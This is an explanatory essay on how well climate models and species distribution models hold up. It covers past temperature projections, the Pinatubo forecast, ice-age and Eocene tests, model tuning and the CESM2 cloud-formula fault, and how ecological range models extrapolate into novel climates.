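Manabe's 1970 projection does better before the correction than after it. Like several others of that decade, it assumed that the atmosphere reaches its new temperature at once, with no delay from the ocean, so it warmed too much for a given forcing. It also left out every greenhouse gas except carbon dioxide, which made the forcing too small, and the two errors roughly cancelled. The average skill across all 17 projections is 0.69 on both measures, so the correction changed which models did well without raising the average.

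The method has weaknesses. In Hansen's scenario C, forcing stays almost flat after 2000 while the ocean keeps warming, so the ratio of warming to forcing is a poor test of the model's physics. RealClimate, a blog by climate scientists, adds that different kinds of forcing may not be equally effective at warming the planet, and that the true forcing is uncertain. A projection can also be rated "consistent" just because the uncertainty is large. For the IPCC's 2001 projection, the uncertainty range of the second score runs from −0.13 to 0.98, which is too wide to show whether the model did well or badly.

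Hausfather has since compared three later generations of models, run in about 2004, 2011 and 2020, with temperatures up to October 2025 (*Comparing climate models with observations*, Skeptical Science). The oldest generation closely matches the observed warming since 1970. Over the same period, the middle generation warms roughly 10 per cent too fast, and the newest warms about 25 per cent too fast because some of its models have a climate sensitivity above 5 °C.

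Most of the years since 1970 had already passed when modellers ran these simulations. In the years since, the error has gone the other way, and for periods starting in about 2003 or later, the observed trend is above the range of the middle 90 per cent of the 2004 models. The world has warmed at about 0.4 °C per decade over the last 15 years. Hausfather thinks part of this is natural variability, since the period began with a strong La Niña, which cools the globe, and ended just after an El Niño, which warms it. He puts the human-caused rate nearer 0.3 °C per decade. Between 1998 and 2012, observed warming fell below the models, but much of that gap closed within a few years, so 15 years is about the shortest period worth judging.

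### The Pinatubo forecast

In June 1991 Mount Pinatubo in the Philippines erupted and put a haze of sulphuric acid droplets into the stratosphere, where they reflected sunlight. *Potential climate impact of Mount Pinatubo eruption* (Hansen, Lacis and colleagues, 1992) gave a forecast about six months later, before most of the cooling had happened. Hansen told The Christian Science Monitor that the eruption was "an acid test" of his ability to simulate climate. His group assumed that the haze would be nearly twice as thick as after the 1982 eruption of El Chichón in Mexico. Their model predicted intense cooling from late 1991, peaking late in 1992, and a return to record warmth later in the decade.

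According to *Pinatubo global cooling on target*, a news report in *Science*, he had forecast a cooling of about half a degree. *The impact of Mount Pinatubo on world-wide temperatures*, by Parker, Wilson and colleagues, found that the surface had cooled by up to 0.5 °C for some months in mid-1992. His forecast was right about the size of the cooling but put it a little too late. Changes in the winds also warmed parts of the continents in the two northern winters after the eruption, and the model that Parker and colleagues used did not fully reproduce this regional warming.

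A correct total could still have come from errors that cancelled, as in Manabe's 1970 projection. Soden, Wetherald and colleagues used the eruption to test a single process, the water-vapour feedback, in *Global Cooling After the Eruption of Mount Pinatubo* (2002). The test mattered because scientists still doubted even the sign of this feedback, as Del Genio noted in *The dust settles on water vapor feedback* (2002).

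The team ran three pairs of simulations, each covering five years from January 1991. Only one simulation in each pair included the observed volcanic haze, so the difference between the two was the effect of the eruption. At the coldest point, the simulated atmosphere had cooled by half a degree and lost about 3 per cent of its water vapour. Satellites recorded nearly the same loss. The simulated loss is about 6 per cent per degree of cooling, the rate that the Clausius–Clapeyron relation gives if relative humidity stays fixed.

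Soden and colleagues then repeated the experiment with the feedback switched off. The air could still dry out, but the radiation calculation ignored the effect of the drying on infrared radiation. Averaged from June 1991 to December 1995, the results were:

| | Average global cooling |
|---|---|
| Model with the water-vapour feedback | 0.31 °C |
| Model without it | 0.19 °C |
| Satellite observations | 0.30 °C |

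Without the water-vapour feedback, the model produces less than two-thirds of the observed cooling. Another feedback of equal strength could make up the difference, but only if the observed drying had no effect. The team also used a satellite channel sensitive to humidity in the upper atmosphere, where vapour is scarce but has a disproportionate effect on the radiation that escapes to space. If the upper air had cooled without drying, the temperature recorded in this channel would have fallen by about 0.8 °C, more than twice the observed drop.

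Soden and colleagues point out that an eruption is an imperfect analog for global warming because it dims sunlight instead of trapping heat. Their model also had fixed clouds and an ocean with only a surface layer. The experiment therefore supports the water-vapour feedback but provides no evidence about clouds.

### Ice ages and hothouses

The Pinatubo eruption changed the global temperature by half a degree, and the world has warmed by about one degree since 1970. Only the distant past offers changes as large as those that models project for a high-emission future. To test a model against an earlier period, modellers give it the greenhouse gas levels, ice sheets, coastlines and Earth's orbit of that time, then compare the climate it computes with temperatures that geologists have inferred from shells, sediments and fossil plants.

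During the Last Glacial Maximum, about 21,000 years ago, ice covered most of Canada and Scandinavia, and the air contained about 190 parts per million of carbon dioxide. The IPCC's Sixth Assessment Report estimates that the world was 5 to 7 °C colder than it was just before industrialisation. Models reproduce the broad pattern of this cooling, which was greater over land than over sea and greatest near the poles.

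Simulating the Last Glacial Maximum is a demanding test of a climate model, but it doesn't fully isolate the model's response to carbon dioxide. The forcing from carbon dioxide depends on the logarithm of its concentration, so a fall from 280 to 190 parts per million changes the forcing by 3.93 × log₂(190/280), or −2.2 W/m². With the IPCC's net feedback of −1.16 W/m² per °C, that accounts for less than 2 °C of the cooling. Much of the rest came from sunlight reflected by the ice sheets, along with changes in dust and other greenhouse gases. A model with the wrong response to carbon dioxide could still match the total cooling if its ice reflected too much or too little sunlight and offset the error.

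Estimates of the glacial cooling used to test models have also changed. James Annan and Julia Hargreaves estimated it at 4.0 °C in 2013, and Jessica Tierney and colleagues at 6.1 °C in 2020. For a given forcing, the implied climate sensitivity is proportional to the cooling, so the later estimate makes it about 50% higher. A model that simulates 5 °C of cooling is too cold by the 2013 estimate but too warm by the 2020 one. Both teams used climate models to fill the gaps between sites with data, so neither reconstruction is fully independent of the models it might be used to test.

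In the early Eocene, about 50 million years ago, the world was 10 to 18 °C warmer than before industrialisation, and relatives of alligators lived in the Canadian Arctic. When modellers added enough carbon dioxide to older models to make the poles this warm, the simulated tropics became hotter than fossil evidence indicates.

Dan Lunt and colleagues (2021) gave eight newer models the same Eocene geography and vegetation. Three matched the evidence for global temperature, the temperature contrast between the tropics and the poles, and carbon dioxide, without changes to their parameters. The models still did poorly at a regional scale, most clearly in the southwest Pacific, where the marine evidence indicates much more warming than they produce. Evidence from nearby land agrees better with the models, so some of the marine temperatures may be wrong.

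The Eocene evidence is imprecise enough that quite different models can match it. Estimates of carbon dioxide range from about 1,150 to 2,500 parts per million, a little more than one doubling. In a model with a typical sensitivity, that range alone changes the simulated temperature by over 3 °C. Tests against past climates are better for ruling out models than for choosing among the rest. Researchers have used them to rule out at least one recent model, whose cloud scheme made the ice age far too cold.

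### Regional trends that models miss

Global temperature is among the quantities climate models simulate best. In *Confronting Earth System Model trends with observations*, Simpson, Shaw and colleagues (2025) reviewed how well models reproduce 27 features of recent climate change. They class ten as successes, including the rise in total water vapour and the growing frequency of marine heatwaves. For seven more, the models get the direction right, but it is doubtful whether they get the size or the causes right. Six are outright discrepancies, and four are too uncertain to judge.

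The most prominent discrepancy is in the tropical Pacific, where the west is warmer than the east. In most models, human influence over recent decades warms the east faster and reduces the contrast, but the observed contrast has grown. Simpson and colleagues examined 495 simulations of 1979 to 2023. Only one had a trend as strong as the average of their main observational dataset, and only 20 exceeded the lowest estimate in that dataset.

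El Niño and slower natural swings make this region highly variable, so some of the mismatch could be chance. On these figures, such a mismatch would rarely occur by chance unless the models also underestimate the Pacific's natural variability. Simpson and colleagues describe experiments that support two other explanations. One is that the models start from a wrong average state of the tropical ocean. The other involves the Southern Ocean, which can cool the tropical Pacific from a distance. Finer grids reduce the error in at least one model, but nobody has a definitive explanation.

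An error in simulated Pacific warming also affects the climate elsewhere, because clouds respond to the pattern of warming. Modellers can isolate this effect by imposing observed sea temperatures on a model and letting only the atmosphere respond. Such experiments link the Pacific error to mismatches in low clouds, radiation and southern hemisphere storminess.

Most models match the long-term rise in global temperature but warm the tropical Pacific too much. Models with less warming in the eastern Pacific also tend to warm less globally. The real world has had little warming in the eastern Pacific but more global warming than this relation would predict. Correcting the Pacific alone might therefore leave many models with too little global warming, which suggests that some of their present agreement with the observed global rise comes from offsetting errors.

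Models and measurements also disagree about the air over deserts and other dry land. In models, water vapour near the surface there has risen at nearly the Clausius–Clapeyron rate, but measurements show no rise on average. The Clausius–Clapeyron relation sets only an upper limit on vapour. Whether vapour actually increases depends on the water supplied by soil, plants or incoming air, which models have to represent with far less certain formulas.

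The Southern Ocean cooled slightly after 1979 and its sea ice spread, while most simulations produce warming and ice loss. The ice has since shrunk abruptly, and some researchers took this as a sign that the models had been right. Roach and Polvani (2026) examined many simulations and dispute that the recent decline brings the models closer to observations.

In an earlier generation of climate models, only simulations with too much global warming lost Arctic sea ice as fast as observed. Their apparent success in matching the ice loss therefore depended on an error in the warming.

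Errors in observations can also cause discrepancies. Researchers once reported that the coldest winter days in northern mid-latitudes were getting colder, which contradicted the models. Weather stations had been disappearing from the warmer part of the region, and once researchers allowed for this, the trend reversed and agreed with the models. Simpson and colleagues also warn that discrepancies are probably easier to publish than successes, and that anyone who checks enough regions and variables will find some discrepancies by chance. Deciding what counts as a discrepancy is also partly a matter of judgement. Their review lists summer warming in western and central Europe as a discrepancy, whereas slides by Shaw, one of its two lead authors, list trends in European summer heatwaves among the successes.

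### What a good fit is evidence for

Given this record, climate models can't be called simply reliable or unreliable. The philosopher Wendy Parker proposes asking whether a model is adequate for a particular purpose. Every model is wrong about something, but its errors matter only if they affect the intended use. The same model may be adequate for estimating global warming by 2050 but inadequate for predicting whether Peru will become wetter, which depends on the temperature of the eastern Pacific.

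The adequacy of a distant projection is hard to establish because there are no observations of 2100 to compare it with. *Building Confidence in Climate Model Projections* (Baumberger, Knutti and Hirsch Hadorn, 2017) analyses how modellers argue from a model's fit with present observations to confidence in its projections. This argument also needs the premise that the processes behind the present fit will still govern the outcome under future conditions. The seed-ripening model in the frost example fitted its region perfectly but failed at the new site because that premise was false.

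Water vapour responds to the temperature of the air, whether haze or carbon dioxide has changed it, which gives a physical reason to carry the Pinatubo result over to global warming. A good match with today's average temperatures is much weaker evidence about future warming. Knutti pointed out in a 2011 talk that, across models, the correlation between present-day temperature and future warming is small, so knowing that a model gets today's temperature right helps little in judging whether its future warming is right.

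Besides fit, Baumberger and colleagues consider two kinds of support for a model: robustness (different models agree) and background knowledge such as physical theory. They conclude that even all three together are not strictly sufficient to show that a model is adequate. Further information can strengthen the case but never prove it.

David Stainforth and colleagues went much further in the 2007 paper that Curry summarised, arguing that a model cannot be calibrated or confirmed for a climate that has never occurred. *Towards reliable projections of global mean surface temperature* (2021) discusses this objection in relation to the common practice of giving more weight to models that reproduced the past well. Researchers often check such weights with a "perfect model" test, in which they treat one model's future as if it were the real one and see whether the weighted average of the others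 predicts it. The objection is that all the models differ from the real climate and share some limitations. If every model lacks the same process, they will predict one another well even though they predict the Earth's climate badly.

Climate models may share an error in the tropical Pacific. Nearly all of the 495 simulations agree with one another there but not with the observations, so agreement among models is not by itself a reason to believe them.

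Martin Carrier and Johannes Lenhard (2019) accept that climate models are difficult to verify but think critics have understated the evidence. They give special weight to striking confirmation, especially when a model succeeds on data not used to build it. Hansen's Pinatubo forecast is an example. They also count causal arguments that do not depend on the model, and a limited form of robustness, in which models that share a causal core but differ in other respects give the same result. Such agreement can support a causal account, but scientists also need independent reasons to believe in the causes. Carrier and Lenhard conclude that models are reliable for some broad features and long-term tendencies of the climate, and for the size of some smaller-scale mechanisms. They find the case less convincing for probabilities, especially of rare events.

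Stainforth and colleagues are logically right, and no test on past data can answer their objection. How much it matters depends on the quantity being predicted. A warmer climate will still consist largely of familiar air, radiation and water vapour, and forecasts of the sign and rough size of global warming made before the warming occurred have done well. But modelled patterns of warming in the Pacific already do not match observations after little more than one degree of global warming, so there is little reason to trust them at three. Ecologists who want to know where beech will grow in 2100 need local temperature, rainfall and humidity, the model outputs that the tests support least.

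## Which parts of a climate model are fitted to data, and where do they fail?

Many of the outputs that climate models simulate poorly depend on parameterizations, the formulas for processes smaller than a grid cell. Modellers set some of the numbers in these formulas by comparing the finished model's output with today's climate. This is a correlative step inside a process-based model, so the fitted numbers, like those in a species distribution model, may not hold in a climate unlike today's.

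### Clouds smaller than a grid cell

A cloud droplet is about 20 micrometres across, and the turbulent updrafts that feed low clouds are 10 to 100 metres wide, according to *Modeling Past Hothouse Climates as a Means for Assessing Earth System Models* (Zhu, Poulsen and Otto-Bliesner, 2024). Shrinking a model's grid cells from 100 kilometres to 100 metres would require a thousand times as many cells in each horizontal direction and time steps about a thousand times shorter. This would take about a billion times the computation, and the model would still need formulas for the droplets.

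A parameterization takes quantities the model has already computed for the whole cell, such as temperature and humidity, and returns the average effect of processes inside the cell. For convection, some models treat all the rising air in a cell as one average plume, while others use a collection of plumes of different sizes. Either way, the modeller must specify how much surrounding air the plumes mix in. For turbulence, the modeller must similarly specify how strongly eddies mix heat and moisture upwards.

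A formula for falling ice shows how this works. Ice crystals in high clouds sink slowly, and their speed helps determine how long the cloud lasts. Several climate models compute it from a relation that Andrew Heymsfield and Leo Donner published in 1990:

v = γ × 3.29 × (ρq)^0.16

The fall speed v, in metres per second, depends on the density of the air, ρ, and the fraction of its mass that is cloud ice, q. The product ρq is the ice content in kilograms per cubic metre. The numbers 3.29 and 0.16 come from measurements in ice clouds. Modellers added the scaling factor γ, which is the number they adjust.

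With 0.01 grams of ice per cubic metre and γ = 1, the crystals fall at 0.52 metres per second and take about half an hour to sink one kilometre. Setting γ to 0.5 doubles that time. More ice then stays aloft, reflecting more sunlight and trapping more infrared radiation. *The Art and Science of Climate Model Tuning* (Hourdin, Mauritsen and colleagues, 2017) shows both effects in four models that share the formula.

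Nobody can measure γ directly, because it partly corrects for the size of the grid cell. If ice fills only a tenth of a cell, its concentration inside the cloud is ten times the cell average, and the formula gives a speed 45 per cent higher than it would for the average concentration. The right γ therefore depends on how patchy the clouds are, which may change in a warmer climate.

### What modellers tune to

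Tuning means choosing parameter values so that the model's output is acceptably close to selected observations. Modellers usually tune single parameterizations first, then whole components such as the atmosphere or the ocean, and finally the coupled model. Hourdin and colleagues surveyed 23 modelling centres in 2014, and 22 reported adjusting parameters in this way.

Modellers most often tune a climate model to match Earth's energy balance, with about 240 W/m² coming in and nearly the same going out. If a model misses that balance by 1 W/m², its global temperature typically shifts by 0.5 to 1.5 °C. Clouds have a net cooling effect of about 20 W/m², which is known only to within several W/m², so adjusting the cloud formulas can correct a 1 W/m² error without contradicting observations. In the survey, 70 per cent of centres called the global energy balance a decisive target, and 65 per cent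 frequently adjusted cloud microphysics, the formulas for droplets and ice crystals.

Modellers disagree about whether to tune to twentieth-century warming. Of the centres surveyed, 35 per cent rated it very important or decisive, while 30 per cent did not consider it at all during development. A climate scientist wrote on RealClimate that, in his experience, most groups do not tune precisely to the observed trend or to a chosen climate sensitivity. A group can still tune loosely to the trend, for example by leaving a sensitive parameter alone once the match looks good.

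The danger is that two errors can cancel. For a gradually rising forcing F, the warming is roughly

ΔT ≈ F / (κ − α)

where α is again the net feedback parameter and κ is the rate at which the deep ocean takes up heat. Consider two invented models, both with κ = 0.8. The first has a forcing of 1.7 W/m² and an α of −1.2, so it warms by 0.85 °C. The second has an α of −0.7, but its pollution haze reflects more sunlight and reduces the forcing to about 1.28 W/m². It also warms by 0.85 °C. The first has a climate sensitivity of 3.3 °C and the second 5.6 °C, and the historical record cannot tell them apart. If greenhouse gases add another 3 W/m² to each, the first reaches 2.4 °C and the second 2.9 °C.

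Something like this may have happened in practice. In 2007 Jeffrey Kiehl found that the more sensitive models in one ensemble tended to have a smaller total forcing, which kept historical warming similar across the ensemble. The pattern was less clear in the next generation of models. In another case, developers at the Geophysical Fluid Dynamics Laboratory in Princeton had a model that warmed too little over the twentieth century. Letting cloud droplets turn to rain at a smaller size improved the match with observed warming, but the size required was below what observations support. The developers ran this test after freezing the model, and the released version kept its weak warming.

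Tuning can also make it harder to improve a model's physics. If modellers have set other numbers to offset an error in a cloud formula, replacing that formula with a more accurate one can make the whole model worse. Gramelsberger, Lenhard and Parker, in *Philosophical Perspectives on Earth System Modeling*, describe a related problem: after many rounds of adjustment, it becomes harder to tell which assumption produces which behaviour. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, the philosopher Mathias Frisch argues that a good fit obtained by tuning still counts in a model's favour, but less than one obtained without it, because an untuned success gives more reason to think the model has the key processes right.

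### CESM2, a better model with a worse past

The Community Earth System Model, developed at the US National Center for Atmospheric Research, shows how a fitted part can fail. Its second version, CESM2, reproduced the size of the twentieth-century warming and matched many present-day observations better than its predecessor did, but its climate sensitivity was 5.3 °C, compared with 4.2 °C in the earlier version.

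There was a reasonable argument that CESM2's higher climate sensitivity was right. Many older models had too much ice and too little liquid water in the clouds over the Southern Ocean. As the climate warms, cloud ice turns to liquid and the clouds reflect more sunlight, which slows the warming. A model that starts with too much ice exaggerates this effect. CESM2 had a more realistic amount of liquid, so its developers should have expected a weaker effect and a higher sensitivity.

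The model had also become more process-based. Zhu and colleagues describe how three successive versions of its atmosphere treat cloud ice. The oldest divides cloud water into ice and liquid using a linear function of temperature alone. The next uses an observed relation between ice formation, temperature and humidity. CESM2 uses nucleation theory and laboratory measurements, and accounts for the particles on which ice forms.

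Simulations of the Eocene gave the first warning that CESM2 may be too sensitive to carbon dioxide. UCAR's *Simulation of past climate shows recent models may be too sensitive* (2020) reports that the model produced tropical land temperatures above 55 °C, too hot for photosynthesis, in places where fossils record rainforest. In later runs on a coarser grid, the global average reached 32.5 °C with three times the preindustrial carbon dioxide, and with four times, the temperature kept rising until the program crashed. Zhu and colleagues estimate that the real average was 28.3 ± 2.5 °C, with carbon dioxide probably at four to nine times the preindustrial level.

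For the Last Glacial Maximum, CESM2 erred in the opposite direction. It cooled by more than 11 °C, while the temperature evidence that the team used as its benchmark gives 4.4 to 6.8 °C. A model that warms too much in one period and cools too much in another probably has feedbacks that are too strong. A mistake in the reconstruction of one period would not easily explain both errors.

In *LGM Paleoclimate Constraints Inform Cloud Parameterizations and Equilibrium Climate Sensitivity in CESM2* (2022), Zhu and colleagues traced the fault by putting older cloud formulas back into CESM2 one at a time. They reran the ice age simulation for 100 years with each version, on a coarser grid and without retuning. They also measured each version's climate sensitivity using a simplified ocean, which gives the standard model a higher sensitivity than the 5.3 °C above.

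| Version | Ice-age cooling after 100 years | Climate sensitivity |
|---|---|---|
| Standard CESM2 | 9.0 °C | 6.1 °C |
| All cloud formulas from the older atmosphere | 6.3 °C | 3.7 °C |
| Older turbulence and shallow convection only | 8.9 °C | 6.2 °C |
| Older ice formation only | 5.9 °C | 3.8 °C |
| Older cloud microphysics only | 6.3 °C | 4.3 °C |
| New formulas, cap on ice crystals removed | 6.9 °C | 5.0 °C |
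| New formulas, shorter time step | 8.2 °C | 4.8 °C |
| New formulas, both changes | 6.4 °C | 4.0 °C |

Restoring the older turbulence formulas made almost no difference, but restoring either the older ice formation formulas or the older microphysics formulas removed the excess cooling. Since either change was enough on its own, the error came from the interaction between the new ice formation and microphysics formulas, and it can't be divided into a share for each.

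The team then found that the new microphysics still contained a cap on the number of ice crystals, left over from an earlier version. The cap was the sum of the crystals from each known source. When the developers installed the new theory of ice formation, they did not add the crystals it predicted to that sum. Newly formed ice could therefore increase the mass of ice in a cloud but not the number of crystals, so the crystals became artificially large and fell out too fast.

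Removing the cap produced about ten times too many crystals in some regions. The microphysics ran in steps of 600 seconds, too long for fast processes. With steps of 75 seconds, the number fell to a realistic level, and even shorter steps changed little.

With both changes and some minor tuning, climate sensitivity fell from 5.3 to 3.9 °C, or from 6.1 to 4.0 °C with the simplified ocean. The repaired model still made the ice age slightly too cold, with an estimated cooling of 7.3 °C once it had fully adjusted. It matched the warming since 1850 about as well as the original because its response to pollution particles had also weakened, by about 20 per cent, which is the same kind of cancellation as in the two invented models. Some comparisons with present-day clouds improved and others got worse.

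The team chose the changes with the ice age in view, so the ice age no longer counts as an independent test of the repaired version. But several other versions in the table fit the ice age just as well, and the team preferred this one because it kept the more advanced physics. Both changes can also be justified without reference to the ice age, because the cap contradicted the formula for ice formation and a numerical result should not depend on the length of the time step.

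A hindcast would probably not have revealed the fault. The team also quadrupled carbon dioxide in both versions and estimated their sensitivities from the response. The estimates differed by 0.2 °C when based on only the first 20 years and by 1.4 °C when based on 150 years.

### Hot models

CESM2 is one of many models in the Coupled Model Intercomparison Project, in which modelling centres run the same experiments every few years and share the results. The project's sixth round supplied the simulations for the IPCC's 2021 report. For decades most models had climate sensitivities between 1.5 and 4.5 °C, but in the sixth round, ten of the 27 models that UCAR counted were above 4.5 °C. Researchers traced much of the increase to clouds, as in CESM2.

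Scientists had often averaged all the models and treated their spread as the uncertainty. But if a third of the models are too sensitive, the average is too warm. To decide whether those models were too sensitive, scientists needed an estimate of climate sensitivity that did not depend on how many models agreed.

In 2020, Steven Sherwood and colleagues estimated climate sensitivity by combining the physical understanding of individual feedbacks, the warming since the nineteenth century, and the evidence from past cold and warm climates. They calculated how probable each body of evidence would be under each possible sensitivity, then multiplied the probabilities. Suppose each of three independent records is a third as probable under a sensitivity of 5 °C as under 3 °C. Each record alone makes 5 °C three times less probable relative to 3 °C than it was before, but together they make it 27 times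 less probable. Sherwood and colleagues found a 66 per cent range of 2.6 to 3.9 °C and a 90 per cent range of 2.3 to 4.7 °C.

The multiplication is valid only if errors in one line of evidence do not recur in another. A shared mistake about how clouds respond to the pattern of warming, for example, would count more than once. When the team varied its assumptions to allow for such problems, the 66 per cent range widened to as much as 2.3 to 4.5 °C, but the standard CESM2 was still outside that range.

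The IPCC reached a similar assessment in 2021. For the first time, it based its range for future global temperature not on model output alone but also on its assessed climate sensitivity and on methods that give less weight to models whose past warming disagrees with observations. The raw simulations remained in the public archive, however, and anyone who averages them still includes the hot models. In 2022 Zeke Hausfather and four other climate scientists warned in *Nature* that many studies of climate impacts were doing this. They suggested keeping only models whose transient response is between 1.4 and 2.2 °C, or studying the effects of a given amount of warming regardless of when it occurs.

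Both remedies deal with global temperature, so a model that passes the filter can still put rain in the wrong place.

Measurements of Earth's energy imbalance, the gap between the energy it absorbs and the energy it loses, have since cast doubt on models at the low end of the climate sensitivity range. Thorsten Mauritsen and colleagues reported in 2025 that the imbalance had more than doubled in about two decades, from roughly 0.6 to 1.3 W/m². It had grown faster than most models simulate, mainly because Earth now reflects less sunlight. The same year, Gunnar Myhre and colleagues found that models with low climate sensitivity did not reproduce the trends in the satellite record.

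This makes the lowest sensitivities harder to defend, although the hottest models are still difficult to reconcile with the ice age and the Eocene. How much harder depends on why there is less reflective cloud. If warming is thinning the clouds, the cloud feedback is strong and the loss will continue. If the cause is cleaner air, with fewer of the pollution particles that brighten clouds, the change is part of the forcing and will end when the air is clean. Twenty-odd years of satellite data do not yet separate the two causes well.

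### Dyson's fudge factors

The physicist Freeman Dyson thought fitted numbers made climate models untrustworthy in principle. He called the numbers fudge factors fitted to the existing climate and saw "no reason to believe" they would still work once the air held more carbon dioxide (quoted in Skeptical Science, *How reliable are climate models?*). In a talk reported by Scientific American (2009), he used clouds as his main example and put the number of such parameters at about 100. In *The Science and Politics of Climate*, he recalled that Manabe had told everybody not to believe the numbers from his own early global models.

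CESM2 failed in nearly the way Dyson described. Its cloud simulation matched the present climate in many respects but performed poorly in two climates unlike it. Zhu and colleagues attribute another case, the runaway warming in Eocene simulations, to radiation and cloud formulas used outside the conditions they suit. The geological record shows no such runaway, and a more detailed model of a small area has remained stable at 57 °C.

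The added carbon dioxide itself is unlikely to make most of the formulas less accurate, though his wording suggests it would. An ice crystal falls the same way in air with 560 parts per million of carbon dioxide. But the mixture of clouds inside a grid cell may change, and the fitted numbers depend on that mixture. The effect of this change varies between model outputs.

The fitted parts of a climate model strongly affect how much global warming it predicts, but they are unlikely to eliminate that warming. With the IPCC's central values for the other feedbacks, the cloud feedback would have to be −2.35 W/m² per °C to limit the warming from doubled carbon dioxide to 1 °C, and the low end of its assessed range is −0.10. High values of warming are much less constrained. The eight versions of CESM2 in the table obey the same conservation laws, but their sensitivities range from 3.7 to 6.2 °C.

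The pattern of warming by latitude depends much less on the cloud formulas. Zhu and colleagues compared Eocene simulations from CESM2 and its two predecessors, whose climate sensitivities were 6.1, 4.2 and 3.2 °C on the same grid. After they interpolated each model's simulations to a global temperature of 28.3 °C, average sea temperatures at most latitudes differed by less than about 2 °C between models. The temperature difference between the tropics and the poles shrank at nearly the same rate in all three, by 1.2 to 1.5 per cent of its preindustrial value per degree of global warming. Zhu and colleagues conclude that ocean processes and the large-scale circulation of the atmosphere set this pattern, at least in this family of models. Some models from other centres reduce the difference too little, so solving the flow equations does not guarantee the right pattern.

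Conservation of energy also limits total rainfall. Condensing vapour heats the air, so rainfall can increase only as fast as the atmosphere can lose that heat, mostly by radiation. The IPCC's 2021 report therefore projects that global rainfall will rise by only 1 to 3 per cent per degree of warming, although the air can hold about 7 per cent more vapour.

Some climate models produce too little rain over monsoon regions and others too much. Many also produce a second band of heavy rain south of the equator in the Pacific, although the real ocean has mainly one band, north of the equator. According to Hourdin and colleagues, tuning often fails to remove such errors, which suggests that the formulas themselves are wrong and not just the numbers in them. Adjusting the existing formulas often moves the error elsewhere. For example, when modellers tune for more realistic week-to-week variation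 in tropical rain, the average climate often gets worse. Some groups are trying to replace the formulas with machine-learned ones.

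## Why do species distribution models become unreliable in novel climates?

Ecologists project a species' range to 2100 by putting a climate model's temperature and rainfall projections, including their errors, into a species distribution model. This second model usually contains nothing like a conservation law. It relies on an association between climate and where the species lives, but factors other than climate also shaped that association.

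### From records to a map

Ecologists look up the climate at each recorded site in climate layers, which are maps with a value such as January rainfall for every grid cell. *Global Patterns of Niche Changes in Alien Mammals* (2026) uses typical species distribution models for 193 mammals, each with at least 20 recorded sites in its native range. The modellers had no data on where each mammal was absent, so they sampled as many sites from the surrounding region as they had records and treated these as absences. They condensed 19 climate variables into four axes that keep over 90 per cent of the variation. Then they fitted 200 small decision trees in sequence, each correcting the errors of the trees before it.

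The fitted model gives every cell a suitability score, and the ecologist picks a cut-off to turn the scores into a range. *Global Potential Distribution of Bactrocera carambolae and the Risks for Fruit Production*, which maps the potential range of a fruit fly that threatens Brazilian orchards, uses two cut-offs. A cell counts as suitable if it scores above the lowest score at any recorded site, and as optimal if it scores above a stricter cut-off that excludes the lowest-scoring tenth of those sites.

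The mammal modellers held back 30 per cent of the sites to test their models and calculated the AUC (area under the curve), which is the probability that a randomly chosen occupied site scores higher than a randomly chosen unoccupied one. Guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect ranking gives 1. They kept only the runs with an AUC above 0.7.

The held-back sites used to test the model lie among the calibration sites and share their climates, competitors and history. A high AUC therefore shows that the model interpolates well, but it is weak evidence of how the model will perform in a climate that none of the sites has.

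### What the records leave out

In 1957 the ecologist G. Evelyn Hutchinson distinguished two meanings of a species' niche. The fundamental niche, F, is the full set of conditions in which a population can grow. The realised niche, R, is the set of conditions in which the species actually lives. If E is the set of climates that exist today, then

R ⊆ F ∩ E

because a species can't live in a climate it doesn't tolerate or in one that doesn't exist. An ecologist fits the model to R. A forecast for a future set of climates E′ requires F ∩ E′, and R is a safe guide to that only if whatever kept R smaller than F stays the same.

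A species may tolerate a much wider range of climates than it occupies in the wild. Monterey pine grows wild at only three places on the Californian coast and on two Mexican islands, yet foresters grow it on millions of hectares in Chile, Australia and New Zealand. Its native sites have dry summers, so a model calibrated on wild trees could easily treat a dry summer as a requirement. But the pine also grows very well in New Zealand, where much of the country has rain all year.

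Even if a species had no competitors and could disperse perfectly, we could not observe its whole niche, because it can occupy only climates that exist. We can't tell from records in the hottest lowlands on Earth how much more heat a species would tolerate. Ecologists call a niche cut off in this way truncated. In *No-analog climates and shifting realized niches during the late quaternary*, Veloz, Williams and colleagues (2011) point out that models tend to treat the edge of the available climates as the edge of the species' tolerance, and so predict losses that may not happen.

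Sometimes the modeller causes the truncation by collecting data from too small an area, and this is easy to fix. *The Relative Impacts of Climate and Land-Use Change*, on birds in the United States, compares each species' range with points up to 500 kilometres outside it. The bobolink breeds across the north of the country and is absent from the south. With southern points in the data, the model could place an upper temperature limit on the bird instead of guessing one. (Whether warmth itself keeps bobolinks out of the south is another matter.)

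A third problem is that climate variables do not always vary together as they do in the calibration data. In the frost example, a rule about annual means worked until a site had an unusually cold winter for its annual mean. Correlated variables are usually condensed into a few axes, as the mammal modellers did, but this can make the failure harder to see. In the version of the example where the gap between the two temperatures varies slightly, a single axis keeps about 99 per cent of the variation but discards the gap, which is the only thing that made the new site different.

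Choosing a few variables by hand also has risks. *Venturing Into the Unknown* modelled alien species on the sub-Antarctic islands, whose climate is unlike any other in the world, and found that the choice of variables was an important source of uncertainty. Forecasters now routinely report the uncertainty from the algorithm and the climate model, but not from the choice of variables.

A species' range also depends on other organisms, which respond to climate too. *Climate Change and the Past, Present, and Future of Biotic Interactions* (Blois, Zarnetske and colleagues, 2013) reviews how climate change can alter the direction, frequency and intensity of interactions between species. For instance, mountain pine beetles have killed pines in parts of western Canada where winters used to be too cold for the beetles. A model calibrated on climate and the pines' earlier range could not have anticipated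 this, because it had no data on the beetles.

Finally, a species may not have reached all the places where it could live, and the model then treats suitable but empty ground as unsuitable. Trees spread slowly, and Veloz and colleagues found signs that the conifers of eastern North America may still be spreading in response to the warming that ended the last ice age.

These errors can go in either direction, so adding a safety margin in one direction won't correct them. Truncation and slow dispersal make a forecast underestimate where the species can live, while a new pest or a correlation that no longer holds can make it overestimate.

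### Past the edge of the data

A model still produces a number for a climate outside its calibration data, and the number depends heavily on the algorithm. Suppose an ecologist has records of a plant from a region where summer temperatures, T, run from 10 to 20 °C, and the plant is more common at the warm end. Logistic regression, a standard method, fits a formula to the log-odds of presence. Writing x for (T − 15)/5, two candidate formulas for the probability p are

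ln[p / (1 − p)] = 2x

ln[p / (1 − p)] = 2x + 0.5 − x²

Within the region, the two formulas' predictions never differ by more than about 0.12, so it would be hard to choose between them with a hundred or so records. The table extends both formulas past 20 °C and adds an invented decision tree and a clamped version of the first formula.

| Summer temperature | First formula | Second formula | Decision tree | First formula, clamped |
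|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 °C | 0.12 | 0.08 | 0.10 | 0.12 |
| 15 °C | 0.50 | 0.62 | 0.55 | 0.50 |
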